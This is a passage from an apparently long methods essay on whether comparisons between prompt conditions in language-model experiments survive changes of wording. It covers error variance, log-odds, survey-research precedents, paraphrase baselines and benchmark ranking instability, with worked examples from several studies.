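Many researchers want to know only whether the acceptance rate changes when they change one thing, so they don't need a rate that holds for every wording and task. In the budget experiment, the model accepted 62% of splits from a human manager and 50% from an AI agent, and the researcher mainly cares about the 12-percentage-point difference. A common defence of such comparisons is that both conditions used the same template, so the template's effect on the answers cancels out.

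### The cancellation argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Both conditions use the same template.
2. The template raises or lowers both rates by about the same amount.
3. Subtracting one rate from the other removes this shared shift.
4. Apart from sampling error, what remains is the effect of the condition.

The ten wordings of the budget proposal had true acceptance rates of 44% to 71% with a human proposer. Suppose an AI proposer lowers all ten rates by 12 points. The rate then falls from 62% to 50% under one wording and from 44% to 32% under another, so both wordings show the same difference. A researcher who used the first wording for human proposers and the second for AI proposers would instead find a difference of 30 points. With the wordings swapped, the AI proposer would seem to do better by 6 points.

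Conditions that share a template still differ in the words that fill it. "A human manager" and "An AI agent" differ in rank as well as in whether they are human, so a model that defers to managers would produce a difference between the conditions even if it treated people and AI systems alike. Subtracting one condition's rate from the other's doesn't remove this effect, because the wording that causes it isn't shared.

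The argument depends on the second step, which is an empirical claim. It is plausible when the template's effect is unrelated to the proposer, as with a lean towards the option listed first. It is less plausible when the effect could depend on the proposer. For example, saying that the proposer "demands" a split might raise a model's rejection rate more when the proposer is a machine. The exit experiments by Ensign and colleagues fit the second step fairly well, since rewording changed how often models left but hardly changed which kinds of conversation they left.

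### Error in a rate and error in a contrast

An observed rate has four parts:

observed rate = condition mean + template effect + template-by-condition interaction + sampling error

The condition mean is the average rate for that condition over all reasonable wordings. The template effect is the shift that one template causes in both conditions, and the interaction is any further shift that it causes in only one of them. The two rates in the budget experiment might break down like this:

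| | Condition mean | Template effect | Interaction | Sampling error | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proposer | 58 | +5 | −2 | +1 | 62 |
| AI proposer | 47 | +5 | +1 | −3 | 50 |
| Contrast | 11 | 0 | −3 | +4 | 12 |

The 5-point template effect cancels out of the contrast, but the interactions and sampling errors remain. Here they nearly offset each other, so the contrast is close to the true value of 11, but they could by chance have compounded each other instead.

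To find the typical error, write A for the variance of the template effect, G for the variance of the interaction in each condition and S for the variance of the sampling error. If these errors are independent, their variances add up, even when one rate is subtracted from another:

error variance of a rate = A + G + S

error variance of a contrast = 2G + 2S

Subtraction removes A but doubles everything else. The contrast therefore has the smaller error only if 2G + 2S is less than A + G + S, which simplifies to

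G + S < A

With 200 runs per condition and rates near 50%, the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so S is 12.5. Suppose the template effect has a standard deviation of 10 points, slightly more than the spread of the ten wordings.

| Standard deviation of the interaction | Typical error of a rate | Typical error of a contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | √(100 + 16 + 12.5) ≈ 11.3 points | √(32 + 25) ≈ 7.5 points |
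| 10 points | √(100 + 100 + 12.5) ≈ 14.6 points | √(200 + 25) = 15.0 points |

The contrast loses its advantage when the interaction has a standard deviation of about 9.4 points. With an interaction of 4 points, using a separate template for each condition would raise the typical error of the contrast from 7.5 to 16 points, because two unrelated template effects would add to the error instead of cancelling.

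Equivalently, the contrast has the smaller error when the observed rates in the two conditions have a correlation above 0.5 across templates. This correlation equals A/(A + G + S). In the table, the correlations are 0.78 and 0.47. A researcher with only one template can't calculate the correlation or G.

Even when a contrast has a smaller error than the rates, it can be too uncertain to use, because contrasts are usually smaller than rates. From sampling error alone, the 12-point contrast in the budget experiment had an interval of plus or minus 9.7 points, which excludes zero. An interaction of 4 points widens the margin to about 14.7 points, so the interval includes zero. Unlimited runs would reduce the margin only to about 11.1 points, because more runs don't reduce the interaction.

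Still, the usual interval is much less misleading for the contrast than for the rate. With the same interaction, the interval around the 62% should be about plus or minus 22 points instead of 6.7, which is more than three times as wide. The interval around the contrast should be only one and a half times as wide as usual. Contrasts have this advantage provided that the interaction is small.

### The same effect on two scales

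These calculations assume that a template adds the same number of points to both rates. That can't always be true, because no rate can exceed 100%. A template that adds 30 points to a rate of 50% can't add 30 to a rate of 80%.

Log-odds have no such limit. They are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so a rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the log-odds grow without bound as the rate approaches 100%. Suppose that changing the condition always adds 1 to the log-odds of acceptance, and three templates start from different rates:

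| Template | First condition | Second condition | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 73% | 23 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Favours acceptance | 88% | 95% | 7 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Favours rejection | 12% | 27% | 15 | 1 | 2.7 |

The direction and the odds ratio are the same for all three templates, but the largest difference in percentage points is more than three times the smallest. A researcher would therefore find a considerable template-by-condition interaction when working in percentage points but none when working in log-odds.

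The appropriate scale for an experiment depends on how the template affects the answers. A language model calculates a score for each possible token and turns the scores into probabilities. At temperature 1, adding a fixed amount to the score for ACCEPT adds the same amount to its log-odds against REJECT. If a template works this way, log-odds are the natural scale. But a template might instead make the model accept in 20% of runs regardless of the offer. The rates of 62% and 50% would then become 69.6% and 60%. The contrast would keep its direction but shrink on both scales, from 12 points to 9.6 and from 0.49 to 0.42 in log-odds.

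A difference in percentage points can disappear when the rates are near 0% or 100%. If a template makes the model accept almost everything, both conditions end up close to 100%. Alexander and Kling's survey had this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, which voted yes at every level of tax. A difference of zero near 100% is therefore poor evidence that the condition doesn't matter.

The odds ratio doesn't solve this problem. At exactly 100% the odds are infinite, and just below it they depend on a few answers. Acceptance in 199 of 200 runs gives odds of 199, and acceptance in 198 gives odds of 99, so one different answer can roughly double the odds ratio.

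### Form-resistant correlations

Survey researchers relied on cancellation long before anyone surveyed a language model. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report that experienced analysts distrust the overall percentages for an opinion question (the "marginals"). They prefer to compare groups of respondents, assuming that the effect of the question's form "cancels out in the contrast". Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser named this assumption "form-resistant correlation".

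In *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, Schuman and Presser (1977) gave comparable groups from national samples of Americans different forms of the same question and checked whether the relationship between education and the answers changed. Education corresponds to the condition here, and the form of the question corresponds to the template.

The assumption held fairly well when they added a middle option or changed how fully the question stated the opposing view, which mainly changed the overall share of people giving each answer. It failed for some changes in the tone of a word, and when they compared open questions with closed ones, or agree/disagree statements with a choice between two positions. In those cases, a researcher could draw different conclusions about education from different forms of nearly the same question. When they first asked whether people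 had an opinion, the results fell between these two groups.

Kalton and Schuman report that asking first whether people had an opinion typically raised "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 points. With those answers excluded, the relationship between opinions and people's backgrounds changed little, as the cancellation argument predicts. However, when people chose what they most wanted in a job from a printed list, men were more likely than women to pick pay and advancement, a difference that did not appear when people answered in their own words.

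A pair of statements about crime shows how cancellation can fail. When the statement said that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, 59.6% of people agreed. When it said that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, 43.2% disagreed. The two figures should have been equal. A tendency to agree with any statement would explain the 16-point gap, and it would not affect comparisons between groups if every group had it to the same degree. But the relationship between education and people's answers also changed with the wording.

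Alwin and Krosnick's later paper, *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared rating a list of values with ranking it. The two methods put the values in a similar order for the sample as a whole but differed on how the values were related within individuals. Form-resistant correlation predicts the opposite, that a change of method can alter the overall result but should leave the relationships intact.

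*A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1988) found that the hypothesis failed in the full sample of 466 American adults, who were asked about the qualities they valued in children. Some people avoided hard choices by rating every quality as equally desirable, which a ranking doesn't allow. Without these people, the results from ratings resembled those that rankings usually give. A template that leads a model to accept every offer causes a similar problem, because the model's answers contain no information about differences between offers.

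Kalton and Schuman conclude that the assumption is often a reasonable approximation but that researchers shouldn't rely on it uncritically. Schuman later defended contrasts more strongly, writing in a 1988 exchange that hundreds of experiments had shown relationships to be "a great deal more robust than marginals" (quoted in Moore, 2012, *What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)*).

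Eleanor Singer, on the other side of that exchange, accepted that a change over time is free of wording error if the wording stays constant. She objected that the change is "still anchored in a particular measurement procedure", so its meaning remains unclear. Similarly, in the budget experiment, even if the template's effect cancels out of the 12 points, we still don't know whether accepting a split measures trust in the proposer, deference or a wish to finish the task. Singer's objection limits how we can interpret a contrast without making the contrast less stable.

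Contrasts may also seem more robust than they are because researchers report them less precisely. Schuman (2012), in *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)"*, observes that researchers usually report a marginal as an exact percentage and a difference as a direction, such as men believing something more than women. A direction is easier to reproduce than an exact number. This is also true of rates, since "the model accepts more often than it rejects" is more robust than "the model accepts 62% of the time". A fair test would compare the size of a contrast with the size of a rate, and contrasts have a smaller advantage on that test.

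### Wrong advice in two places

A single experiment on misleading advice produced both a contrast that survives rewording and one that doesn't. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) gave the model Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions that it had consistently answered correctly, and added a note recommending a wrong answer. The note came either before the question, at the end of the system prompt, or after the answer options. In some runs it only named the wrong answer, and in others it also gave a persuasive false argument.

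A writer who had not seen the original template wrote a new one, with a different system prompt, question layout, answer instruction and introduction to the note. Ni finalized the new template before looking at any of its results. Ni tested it only with notes that sounded certain, so the table below leaves out the hedged notes that Ni also tried with the original. The table shows the model's error rates, averaged over the two speakers used with both templates.

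| Advice | Template | Before the question | After the options | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer with false argument | Original | 75.2% | 54.4% | −20.8 |
| Wrong answer with false argument | New | 59.2% | 37.4% | −21.8 |
| Wrong answer only | Original | 15.8% | 33.9% | +18.1 |
| Wrong answer only | New | 13.2% | 15.0% | +1.8 |

For notes with an argument, the new template lowered both error rates by 16 or 17 points, so the changes nearly cancelled and the contrast changed by only 1 point. For notes without an argument, the new template hardly changed the error rate when the note came before the question, but lowered it by 19 points when the note came after the options, so most of the contrast disappeared. The contrast also falls when measured in log-odds, from about 1.0 to 0.15.

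Ni's main result is the difference between these two contrasts, which measures how much more an early position favours an argument than a bare note. The difference was 31.8 points with the original template and 24.1 with the new one. Only the first figure includes hedged notes, which lower it. With confident notes alone, the original template gave 39.0 points. With the new template, the difference therefore kept its direction and remained large, but it shrank by more than a third.

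The wording may not account for all of this change, because the runs with the new template also used different hardware and a higher limit on answer length. Ni therefore treats them as a replication rather than a measurement of the effect of wording. A third template, tested only with bare notes, showed a position effect in the same direction, but so many of its outputs ended without an answer that the missing answers could have reversed the effect.

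### Five training runs and three wordings

*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compares a model before and after training that rewarded it when an automatic checker found its answer correct. The checker looked for the answer inside a box, and the researchers wanted to know whether the trained model would still put its answer after four hash signs when a prompt asked for that.

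Qwen2.5-7B was trained five times with different random seeds, and each version was tested on 300 mathematics problems using three wordings of the request for hash signs. The wordings were very similar, telling the model to "output", "give" or "present" the final answer. But before this training, the model followed one of them 96.00% of the time and the others 86.67% and 84.33%. The table shows how many percentage points training added to or subtracted from these rates.

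| | Original wording | Paraphrase A | Paraphrase B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before training | 96.00% | 86.67% | 84.33% |
| Change in run 83 | −32.67 | −44.67 | −52.67 |
| Change in run 84 | −71.33 | −41.00 | −57.00 |
| Change in run 85 | +2.00 | +11.00 | +10.33 |
| Change in run 86 | −34.67 | −37.67 | −42.67 |
| Change in run 87 | −71.00 | −59.00 | −63.33 |

Each run's change had the same direction under all three wordings, but its size varied. The choice of scale explains only part of that variation. Run 83's changes differ by 20 points but are nearly equal in log-odds, at −2.6, −2.2 and −2.5. Run 84's changes differ a great deal on both scales, and are −4.3, −2.0 and −2.7 in log-odds.

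Run 85 shows a ceiling effect. With the original wording, the untrained model missed the requested format on only 12 of the 300 problems, so the rate at which it followed the format could rise by no more than 4 points. Training cut the misses to 6. With paraphrase A, training cut them from 40 to 7, a much larger improvement in points. The odds ratios also differ, at about 2 and 6, but they rest on so few misses that chance could explain the difference.

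Subtraction did not always make the results more stable. After training, run 86's rates ranged over about 20 points across the three wordings, while its changes ranged over 8, so most of the template effect cancelled. Run 84's rates after training ranged over 21 points and its changes over 30, so the template effect did not cancel. Its changes still went in the same direction under all three wordings because they were very large.

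A change of wording can more easily reverse a smaller effect. Chang and colleagues also trained versions of the model to use hash signs. They measured how much more accurate these were than the box-trained versions when the prompt asked for hash signs, then subtracted the same gap for prompts that asked for a box. An answer counted only if it was in the requested format. In run 85, the result was −5.00, −1.33 or +1.67 points depending on the wording, so a researcher who used only one template could have reported an effect in either direction. The agreement between the five runs is also weak evidence about other wordings, because all five used the same three.

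### A bargaining experiment with one wording

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) found a large contrast without testing any paraphrases. Copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups choosing among four plans. One representative requested a plan, another made the only offer, and all three voted. If any voted no, every group received a fallback payoff. Two of the plans left all three groups better off than the fallback, but the plan that was best for the proposer's group left one group worse off.

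Ali ran two copies of the proposer in each of 60 games. Both received the payoffs, the request and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also received the number of groups that would gain under each plan. The copy with these counts reached an agreement that benefited everyone in 31 of the 60 games, compared with 6 for the copy without them. In 26 games only the copy with the counts reached such an agreement, and in one game only the other copy did. The difference is (26 − 1)/60, or 41.7 percentage points, with an interval of 18.8 to 58.5.

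Pairing the two copies removes differences between games, just as a shared template removes a template effect. It helped only a little here because the outcomes in the two conditions had a correlation of only about 0.2. The standard error is about 6.8 points with pairing, compared with about 7.5 for the same totals from unrelated games.

An earlier experiment with 60 other games found a rise from 1 agreement without the counts to 37 with them, or 60 points. The proposer with the counts also received an explanation of them and an extra reminder of the voting rule, so the experiment was not a second wording of the same comparison. Ali warns that subtracting one effect from the other would not show how much the reminder contributed, because the games and dates also differed. Odds ratios would exaggerate the gap between the experiments. The ratio is about 95 in the earlier experiment and 10 in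 the later one, but one more agreement without the counts in the earlier experiment would have reduced its ratio to 47.

The counts very probably increased agreements in games like these, and a new wording would have to interact unusually strongly with them to reverse a difference of 41.7 points. With another template, the difference could be closer to 20 points or to 60. The difference also doesn't measure how well the proposer did. The proposer with the counts offered a plan that benefits everyone in 31 of 60 games, about the same as the half expected from picking one of the four plans at random.

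## When comparisons between conditions fail as well

The cancellation argument holds only if the conditions differ in nothing but the factor under study. But a researcher can change a factor in a prompt only by changing the words, and the model may respond to the new words themselves or to what they suggest about the rest of the situation. Its response may also depend on the surrounding template. Even when a comparison is sound, the usual significance tests can give wrong results because they treat answers to prompts with the same wording as independent.

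### The condition is also a change of wording

Many experiments on bias edit one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and count how often the answer changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, asked how many of those answers would have changed after any edit. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, and left out questions where gender matters. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers from a small version of the model DeepSeek-R1. Paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed 14.1%, which is not significantly different. For a larger version, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but significant difference.

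Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment because it combines the factor of interest with the particular words that express it. A researcher can make a patient female by changing the pronouns, writing "a woman" or adding a line that gives the patient's gender, and each version might affect the model differently. Likewise, the AI proposer in the budget experiment could be "An AI agent", "An automated system" or "A chatbot", and "the effect of an AI proposer" has no single value until the researcher decides which phrases count. Lin describes an extreme case in which Li and Qi (2025) simulated Chinese participants in Chinese and American participants in English, so the design can't separate the effect of culture from the effect of language.

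To separate the factor from its wording, Yang and colleagues compare each edit with a paraphrase of the same size:

1. Measure what share of the prompt's tokens the edit changes. In one patient's message of 58 tokens, the gender swap changes a single token, or 1.7%.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original message and change the same share. Here it replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".
3. Measure how far the model's answer moves from the original under the edit, and how far under the paraphrase.
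4. Test whether the edit moves the answers further than the paraphrase does, on average over all the prompts.

The paraphrase has to change about as much of the prompt as the edit it is compared with, because heavier paraphrases change more answers. When Llama 3.1 8B had to decide whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens flipped about 6% of its answers, and paraphrases that altered 60% flipped about 14%. Compared with a heavy rewrite, a one-word edit would look harmless even if it had a real effect.

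Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a set of patient cases whose creators had concluded that models are sensitive to a patient's gender and writing style. They used 100 cases, three yes-or-no questions about treatment, two Llama models and four edits: swapping the gender, removing it, adding hesitant phrases, and adding "colorful" language such as exclamations. With five measures of change, this gave 120 tests. After correction for multiple testing, only 5 showed an effect beyond the paraphrase baseline, all for colorful language on the smaller model.

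The 120 tests cover only 24 combinations of edit, question and model, each measured in five ways, so they are not 120 separate findings. The five positive results come from two of those combinations. A hundred cases are also too few to rule out modest effects. Still, comparing against paraphrases changes the conclusion a great deal. In a separate analysis, 14 of the 24 combinations produced more change than rerunning the original prompt, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The two analyses use different statistics, which may explain part of the drop. The method can detect a strong effect, since swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers to "Is this patient male?", 84 percentage points more than a paraphrase did.

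The MedQA figures alone don't show that a contrast between male and female patients would be spurious, because they are flip rates, which count changed answers regardless of direction. If the gender swap's flips all went from treatment to no treatment and the paraphrase's flips went equally in both directions, only the swap would lower the treatment rate.

But the effects of paraphrasing don't always cancel out. Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which GPT-2 Large, a very old model, decided whether to give patients pain relief. Of 28 comparisons between demographic groups, 5 showed a significant difference in the average probability of refusing treatment. In 4 of those 5, paraphrasing one group's cases also shifted the average significantly. An experiment with a single template is more exposed to this problem because it has no other wordings to balance the one it uses for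 each condition.

### Why the flip rate misses small shifts

The flip rate also doesn't count changes in probability that leave the model's most likely answer the same. If a new proposer lowers the probability of acceptance from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer is still ACCEPT, so the flip rate is zero.

Researchers who can see the model's probabilities can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. For two sets of answer probabilities P and Q with the average M, it is

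JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the sum, over the possible answers, of P × log₂(P/M). The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For the fall from 95% to 85% it is about 0.02. It would also be 0.02 for a rise from 85% to 95%, so it registers a shift without showing its direction.

To recover the direction, Yang and colleagues used a regression on log-odds:

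change in log-odds = β × d + error

Here d is +1 when the edit changes a person to female and −1 when it changes a person to male. Because the edits are made in both directions, an effect that editing has equally on all texts doesn't contribute to β.

They applied all three measures to 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, and asked the model Qwen3-32B for each person's profession.

| Measure | Gender swap compared with paraphrase |
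|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.7 points higher |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.005 higher |
| Regression | Swap to female lowers the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 |

The bias changed almost none of the answers, because the model's log-odds were typically 15 or more from zero. A fall of 0.5 in log-odds, from 15 to 14.5, leaves the probability above 99.999%. The same fall would take an undecided model from 50% to about 38%, so the bias could matter for biographies that leave the profession in doubt.

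This result is encouraging for comparisons between conditions, because a directional effect was still detectable against the paraphrase baseline. But detecting it took thousands of biographies, which gave thousands of different sentences in which to change the gender. Running one budget proposal 200 times gives only one sentence to change.

The same distinction between size and direction weakens one of the paper's negative results. On 70 hypothetical decisions from the bias test DiscrimEval, describing a person as Black instead of white raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of a favourable answer by 1.00 on average. Yang and colleagues report that none of 14 such demographic changes shifted the answers significantly more than a paraphrase did, but their tests compared only the size of the shifts. If a demographic change mostly raised the log-odds while paraphrases raised some and lowered others,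 the average effects would differ even if the shifts were equally large. Comparing the average signed shifts would have tested for this difference.

### The condition changes what the model infers

Changing the wording of an experiment doesn't change a human participant's background or circumstances. A model fills in these details from the prompt, and Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that it may fill them in differently for each condition.

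Gui and Toubia had GPT-4o mini play a shopper and decide whether to buy one of 40 supermarket products, at prices from zero to twice the regular price. They put the same question to about 1,000 people, who bought less as the price rose. The model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell. When asked to fill in what the shopper had paid last time, the model gave higher figures if the current price was higher. Its figures for the price of a competing product and the number of days until expiry rose as well. These may well vary together in real sales data, but an experiment on price must hold the other factors fixed.

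Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous prompt. "The product is priced at $4" could mean that somebody set the price at $4 as a test, or that the shopper found the product at that price. In the second case, the price is a clue about the shop. In the budget experiment, "A human manager" might suggest an office where refusing a superior has consequences, while "An AI agent" might suggest a routine automated exchange. The template describes the project in the same words both times, but the 12-point difference could be partly due to a difference in the implied workplace.

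Stating the missing details is only a partial remedy. Giving the simulated shoppers an age, an income and other characteristics brought the results closer to the human ones but didn't fix them. When Gui and Toubia also stated the price of a product competing with Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, and then they always did. Real shoppers often don't notice a competitor's price, but including it in the prompt made it decide the simulated shoppers' choices. In another test, Gui and Toubia increased the number of characteristics in stages from 14 to 30, and the error relative to real people's choices first fell and then rose.

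They propose telling the model about the experiment, including that the price was random and the range it came from. This reduced the error for every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of buying fell from 53 points to 40. That is still very large, since answering 50% every time could never be off by more than 50 points. The new prompt also told the model to act as an expert predicting what customers would do, whereas the old one told it to be a customer, so revealing the design may not explain all of the improvement.

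In a review, Lin also objects that announcing the experiment to the model may change the psychological process the researcher wants to simulate. This objection is stronger when the researcher wants to measure the model's own preferences. For example, if the prompt reveals that the experiment compares human and AI proposers, a model trained to be fair might respond by treating the two alike.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, later proposed testing for the problem before trying to correct it. They borrowed the negative control outcome from epidemiology, which is something that the condition could not affect in reality but that would change if the imagined background changed. In one experiment, simulated users talked to an assistant that either praised or criticized a book. The researchers then asked the users about characteristics such as their race and political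 party. For most of the models, the answers differed between the conditions, even though an assistant's opinion of a book cannot change a user's race.

Their measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in the share of each answer. If 60% of simulated users are Democrats and 40% Republicans in one condition, and 45% and 55% in the other, the distance is (0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.15. Small samples produce some distance by chance, so a value slightly above zero is weak evidence that the conditions differ.

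To reduce the distance, Lin and colleagues took some of the details the model had invented, added them to both conditions and reran the experiment. In a survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the distance for several models, while adding details directly related to the question's topic reduced it. The measured effect of the condition also changed over the first few rounds before settling, which suggests that differences in the imagined users had distorted the original estimate. The procedure had little effect with GPT-OSS-20B, and an effect that has settled may still contain some bias.

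A researcher could run the same check on the budget experiment by asking, after each version of the offer, how large the company is or whether the project could find another partner. If the answers depend on who made the offer, the conditions differ in more than the proposer.

The best defense of these comparisons is that the model's inferences are part of the effect being measured. Gui and Toubia wanted to predict what people would do, so anything the model made up was an error. A researcher studying the model itself may only want to know whether, in practice, it accepts offers less often when they are labelled as coming from an AI. For that purpose only the total effect matters, whether it comes from distrust of AI or a guess about the workplace. The defense fails when the claim is about why the model accepts fewer offers, because a guess about the workplace is not a preference for humans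 over AI systems.

### The effect depends on the template

The Coca-Cola experiment also shows an interaction between template and condition. Adding one line about a competitor made the response to price abrupt rather than smooth, so the same price change had different effects with and without that line. Similarly, most of the position effect for Ni's bare notes disappeared when the template changed.

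Averaging the contrast over several templates helps if the templates distort it in different directions, because the distortions then partly cancel out, but not if they all distort it in the same direction.

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, appear to have found such a case. They had models classify sentences with a slot for a racial group, such as "It was a splendid show of ___ heritage", as negative, neutral or positive. A fair classifier's errors should not depend on which group fills the slot. Most models wrongly rated sentences about White people as negative more often than the average for all groups. Sentences about African Americans often showed a similar pattern. The pattern appeared to varying degrees in three sets of templates, both in models with extra training for the task and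 in models that were only prompted.

Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are prejudiced against White people. They suggest the cause is markedness, the habit of naming a characteristic only when it departs from what the writer takes as the default. American texts often mention that a president is Black but seldom that one is White, so putting "White" and "Black" in the same slot of a template means comparing a rare phrase, "a White president", with a common one.

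The results for some of the sentences could have another explanation, because praise for "White heritage" is common in racist writing and a model might reasonably classify it as hostile. That can't easily explain the results for plain job descriptions, where every model was less likely to rate the White versions as positive. Kohankhaki and colleagues acknowledge that a direct test of markedness would require training a model on text that names every group's race equally often. The models they used are also small and old by current standards, and the newer ones tended to show smaller gaps.

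If they are right, agreement between templates can be misleading. Three sets of sentences gave similar results because all three named the group outright. The budget experiment has the same weakness, since people write "a manager" far more often than "a human manager". Ten paraphrases that contain the word "human" would all share this unusual wording. A third condition with plain "A manager" would show how much the word "human" matters, but it would be an imperfect control because "a manager" could also be an AI.

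### Many answers to the same few wordings

Some companies now test advertising on simulated customers before showing it to real ones. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) examines how often such tests find a difference that doesn't exist.

Researchers gave ten models the profiles of various shoppers, showed them a sentence from a customer who wanted to buy sneakers, and asked whether they would be interested in the product too. They split 50 paraphrases of the sentence into two halves and compared the halves as if they were two different messages. Both halves had the same meaning, so every significant difference was a false positive. Two standard tests should have produced false positives about 5% of the time, but in the worst settings they did so more than 80% of the time. With 50 shoppers, five paraphrases per half and five runs of each, the false positive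 rate for one of these tests, the sign test, was between 35% and 71% for nine of the models. The tenth model always said yes, so there was no difference for the test to detect.

The sign test counts how many shoppers prefer each half and treats each shopper as an independent vote. But the shoppers all read the same sentences. If most of them dislike the word "trainers", most will tend to prefer the half that uses it less, and 50 votes then contain little more information than one.

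Adding shoppers makes this worse. Suppose each paraphrase moves all the shoppers' answers up or down together, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With five paraphrases in each half, the halves will typically differ by √(2 × 100/5) ≈ 6.3 points, however many shoppers there are. Suppose also that the difference between halves varies from one shopper to another with a standard deviation of 20 points. A standard test sees only this second kind of variation:

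| Shoppers | Standard error the test uses | Actual typical error | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 points | 8.9 points | about 17% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 6.9 points | about 42% |
| 500 | 0.9 points | 6.4 points | about 78% |

The actual error hardly falls below 6.3 points, while the test's estimate of that error keeps shrinking. Extra runs for each shopper have the same effect, because they reduce the random variation in each shopper's answers but not the shared shift.

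Helm and Priebe propose a test that treats the paraphrase as the unit of analysis. It averages the difference over all the shoppers for each paraphrase, then randomly flips the signs of those averages many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. Its false-positive rate was between 0% and 8% in the settings they tabulate.

They also compared sneakers with boots, where a real difference was possible. With 50 shoppers, five paraphrases and five runs, the new test found a difference for the model Ministral 14B in 49% of samples. Increasing the number of runs to 20 left that figure unchanged, but increasing the number of paraphrases to 20 instead raised it to 100%. Some of this gain comes from the arithmetic of the test. Five differences have only 32 possible patterns of signs, so an exact two-sided version of the test could never produce a p-value below 2/32, or 0.0625.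 The rejections at the 5% level with five paraphrases presumably come from the random approximation.

A good objection to the 80% figure is that the two halves contained different sentences, which a shared template would have prevented. If both messages use the same sentence and only the product changes, any shift that the sentence causes for both products cancels out. Any difference in the sentence's effect between the two products (the interaction) does not cancel, and the usual interval around the budget experiment's 12-point contrast does not account for it.

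### Comparing models on one template

When two models receive exactly the same text, the effect of its wording cancels out of the comparison only if it is the same for both models. Often it isn't, which makes the measured difference between them unreliable.

Mizrahi and colleagues showed this in 2024 with 20 models, 39 tasks and well over a hundred paraphrases of the instruction for most tasks. One task asked for a word without a particular letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instruction lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large from 54% to 12% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL from 19% to 81%. This reversed the models' ranking, from a 35-point lead for the smaller model to a 69-point lead for the larger one.

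To compare whole rankings, they used Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. In 15 of 25 tasks, two paraphrases produced rankings with a negative tau, meaning that most pairs of models switched order. T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one paraphrase and ninth with another.

These are worst cases. With so many paraphrases and only 100 examples for each, a search for the most contradictory pair will find some reversals by chance, especially between models of similar ability. Scoring for most tasks also required an exact match, and Hua and colleagues later found much more stable rankings when a judge model scored the answers. Still, chance can't easily explain a 62-point rise after a change of verb.

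*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing benchmark questions lowered most models' accuracy but largely preserved their ranking, as the cancellation argument predicts. One possible reason this differs from the 2024 result is that the 2025 study paraphrased individual questions, as Li and colleagues did, so the effects of the paraphrases could average out.

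When a language model does the scoring, the wording of its instructions matters too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranked four recent models using five paraphrases of the judging prompt. For open-ended dialogue, the ranking never changed. But for the correctness of answers to reading questions, tau averaged 0.18. If there were no ties, this means about 59% of pairs of models kept their order from one prompt to another, compared with 50% expected by chance.

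Answers can change with the wording even when their average stays stable, as Hua and colleagues found. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how reliable answers are across paraphrases as well as average accuracy.

Comparisons of effects between models need the same care. Helm and Priebe report that Ministral 8B preferred sneakers and Qwen3 8B preferred boots, and conclude that the choice of model can decide the result of a simulated survey. The example is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even with 50 shoppers and 20 paraphrases, their test detected a preference in only 7% of samples from Qwen3 8B, hardly more than the 5% expected if the model had none.

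Significance can mislead in the opposite way, by suggesting a difference between models that react alike. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patients' gender and asked about care at home, the two Llama models' answers shifted by almost the same amount. Only the larger model's shift exceeded its variation between reruns, because that variation was smaller. Reporting that only the larger model was sensitive to gender would mistake this difference in noise for a difference in sensitivity.

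Rankings usually hold up when the gaps between models are wide, but a wide gap under one template doesn't guarantee the same ranking under another, as the two Flan-T5 models show. The risk is greatest when the template suits one kind of model. Suppose that calling a request hypothetical makes weaker models flatter the user more but doesn't affect stronger models. A test of flattery that phrases every question hypothetically would then exaggerate the gap between them, and adding more questions in the same style would make the estimate more precise without correcting the exaggeration.

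## How to design and read these experiments

A researcher can avoid most of these mistakes by writing several templates, using each one in every condition, and counting the differences between templates as error. This doesn't require more calls to the model.

### Choosing the wordings

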